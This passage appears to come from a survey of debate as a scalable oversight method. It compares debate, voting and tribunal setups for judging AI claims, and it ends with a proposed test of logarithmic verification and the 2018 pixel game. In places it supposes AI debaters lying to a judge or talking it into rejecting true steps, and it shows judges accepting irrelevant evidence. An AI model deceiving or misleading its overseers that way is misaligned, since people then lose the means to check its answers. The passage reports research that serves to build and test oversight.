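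Tools can go to the debaters instead. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave some debaters a calculator but never gave one to the judge. They argue that judge accuracy is a misleading measure, because a judge who believes everything an AI says will look accurate as long as the AI is usually honest. They measure how much an AI gains by telling the truth:

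log(belief in the true answer when the AI argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the AI argues for it).

If a judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 80% when the AI is honest and 60% when it lies, honesty's advantage is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who trusts the AI blindly gives the same probability in both cases, so the advantage is zero. On 100 grade-school math problems, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than a baseline that ignored the AI and rewarded it for agreeing with the judge's own answer. The experiment was small, and it measured incentives only for models that the researchers had told which side to take.

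### Fact-checking at equal cost

A debate takes many more model calls than a single verdict, so some of its advantage may come from extra computing. *VeRA* (2026) compared debate with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. The single judge accepted about 25 of the 137 wrong answers on average, and debate accepted three. Debate also rejected fewer right answers, 21 instead of 28. But debate used up to 25 calls per answer and the judge used one, so the comparison doesn't show how well 25 independent verdicts would have done.

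*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single model and with a majority of three on 500 real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Two debaters argued for and against each claim, and a moderator chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o giving the verdicts, before any special training.

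| Method | Fact-checkers' evidence | Evidence from automatic search | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Majority of three | 71.2% | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Debate | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |

He and colleagues put the cost per claim at about 0.6 cents for one model, 2.8 cents for a majority vote and 2.1 cents for debate, which used a smaller model for the debaters. Debate cost less than a majority vote and scored three to five points higher. But the quality of the evidence mattered much more, since debate lost 18 points when automatic search replaced the fact-checkers' evidence.

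About three in five claims in this dataset are false, so answering "refuted" every time would score about 60%. None of the untrained methods reached that with evidence from automatic search. After training a small Llama moderator on synthetic debates, He and colleagues raised its accuracy to 72% with such evidence. It scored 65% without evidence, so the evidence added only seven points. Training also stopped the moderator from defaulting to neutral verdicts when the debaters disagreed. Before training, it wrongly answered "conflicting evidence" 26% of the time, twice as often as a single model did.

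A later comparison was less favorable to giving models different roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same passages for 300 claims from the same dataset. In its "Tribunal" method, two models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and software checked that the quotations were in the passages. An auditor then decided what each quotation established, without knowing which side had proposed it. If no quotation survived, the Tribunal gave no verdict.

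| Method | Correct out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Five votes by the 9B judge | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge, overruled by Tribunal verdicts | 195 | About 21,000 | 157 |

Asking the same model five times and adding a Tribunal each gained about three points, using roughly the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The Tribunal did worse by itself because it gave no verdict on almost half the claims. A larger judge also did worse because it gave no verdict more often, though the verdicts it gave were slightly more accurate. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the instructions on the smaller model and turned off step-by-step reasoning, so a larger model might do better with other settings.

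The findings of this study and the one by He and colleagues conflict on whether opposing roles work better than voting. The two studies used different models and rules, and the Tribunal's strict rule for admitting evidence explains much of its poor result. With equal resources, an overseer can't assume that a debate will work better than several independent readings of the same evidence.

The overseer also cannot assume that models from different companies make different mistakes. Qwen's 27B judge and Google's Gemma judge were both wrong about 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models, which differ in size, made less similar errors than this pair did.

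Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The Tribunal still gave a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One of these was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about another story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it against the claim, the software confirmed that the quotation was real, and the auditor concluded that the claim came from a prank website, although the quotation had nothing to do with the claim. A larger auditor rejected the quotation and allowed fewer such verdicts overall, but the same caution led it to reject some good evidence.

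### Longer arguments with the same few checks

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, in their model of debate, the number of bits the overseer reads needs to grow only with the logarithm of the argument's length. None of these experiments tests whether that holds in practice. The fictional-worlds experiment varied the number of questions but kept the descriptions about a page long, and the judge, rather than an opponent, chose the questions. Kenton and colleagues varied the number of rounds but not the length of the underlying argument. Guan and colleagues varied the size of the computation, but they used a single prover, random checks and only robust computations.

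A direct test would need arguments of very different lengths, each with at most one false step. One AI could write out all the steps, another could name one to dispute, and the judge could check only that step. For an argument of s simple steps, the judge would read log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is seven bits for 16 steps and 19 for 65,536, and would check one step in both cases. If accuracy fell as arguments got longer, the researchers could measure whether the opponent had failed to find the error or the judge had failed to check it properly. They would also need honest arguments of the same lengths, to see how often an opponent persuades the judge to reject a true step.

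In 2018, Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. The players could say anything about the picture, but each had only one check, which was to reveal a single pixel. If Alice said a spot was the cat's green eye and Bob knew it was brown, he could reveal it and win. If he didn't reveal it, the judge could assume the spot was green. Bob could still say that the green spot was a blade of grass, and Alice could reply that grass would continue above or below it. In informal games, players who knew the rules well found it extremely difficult to lie, but Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment for later.
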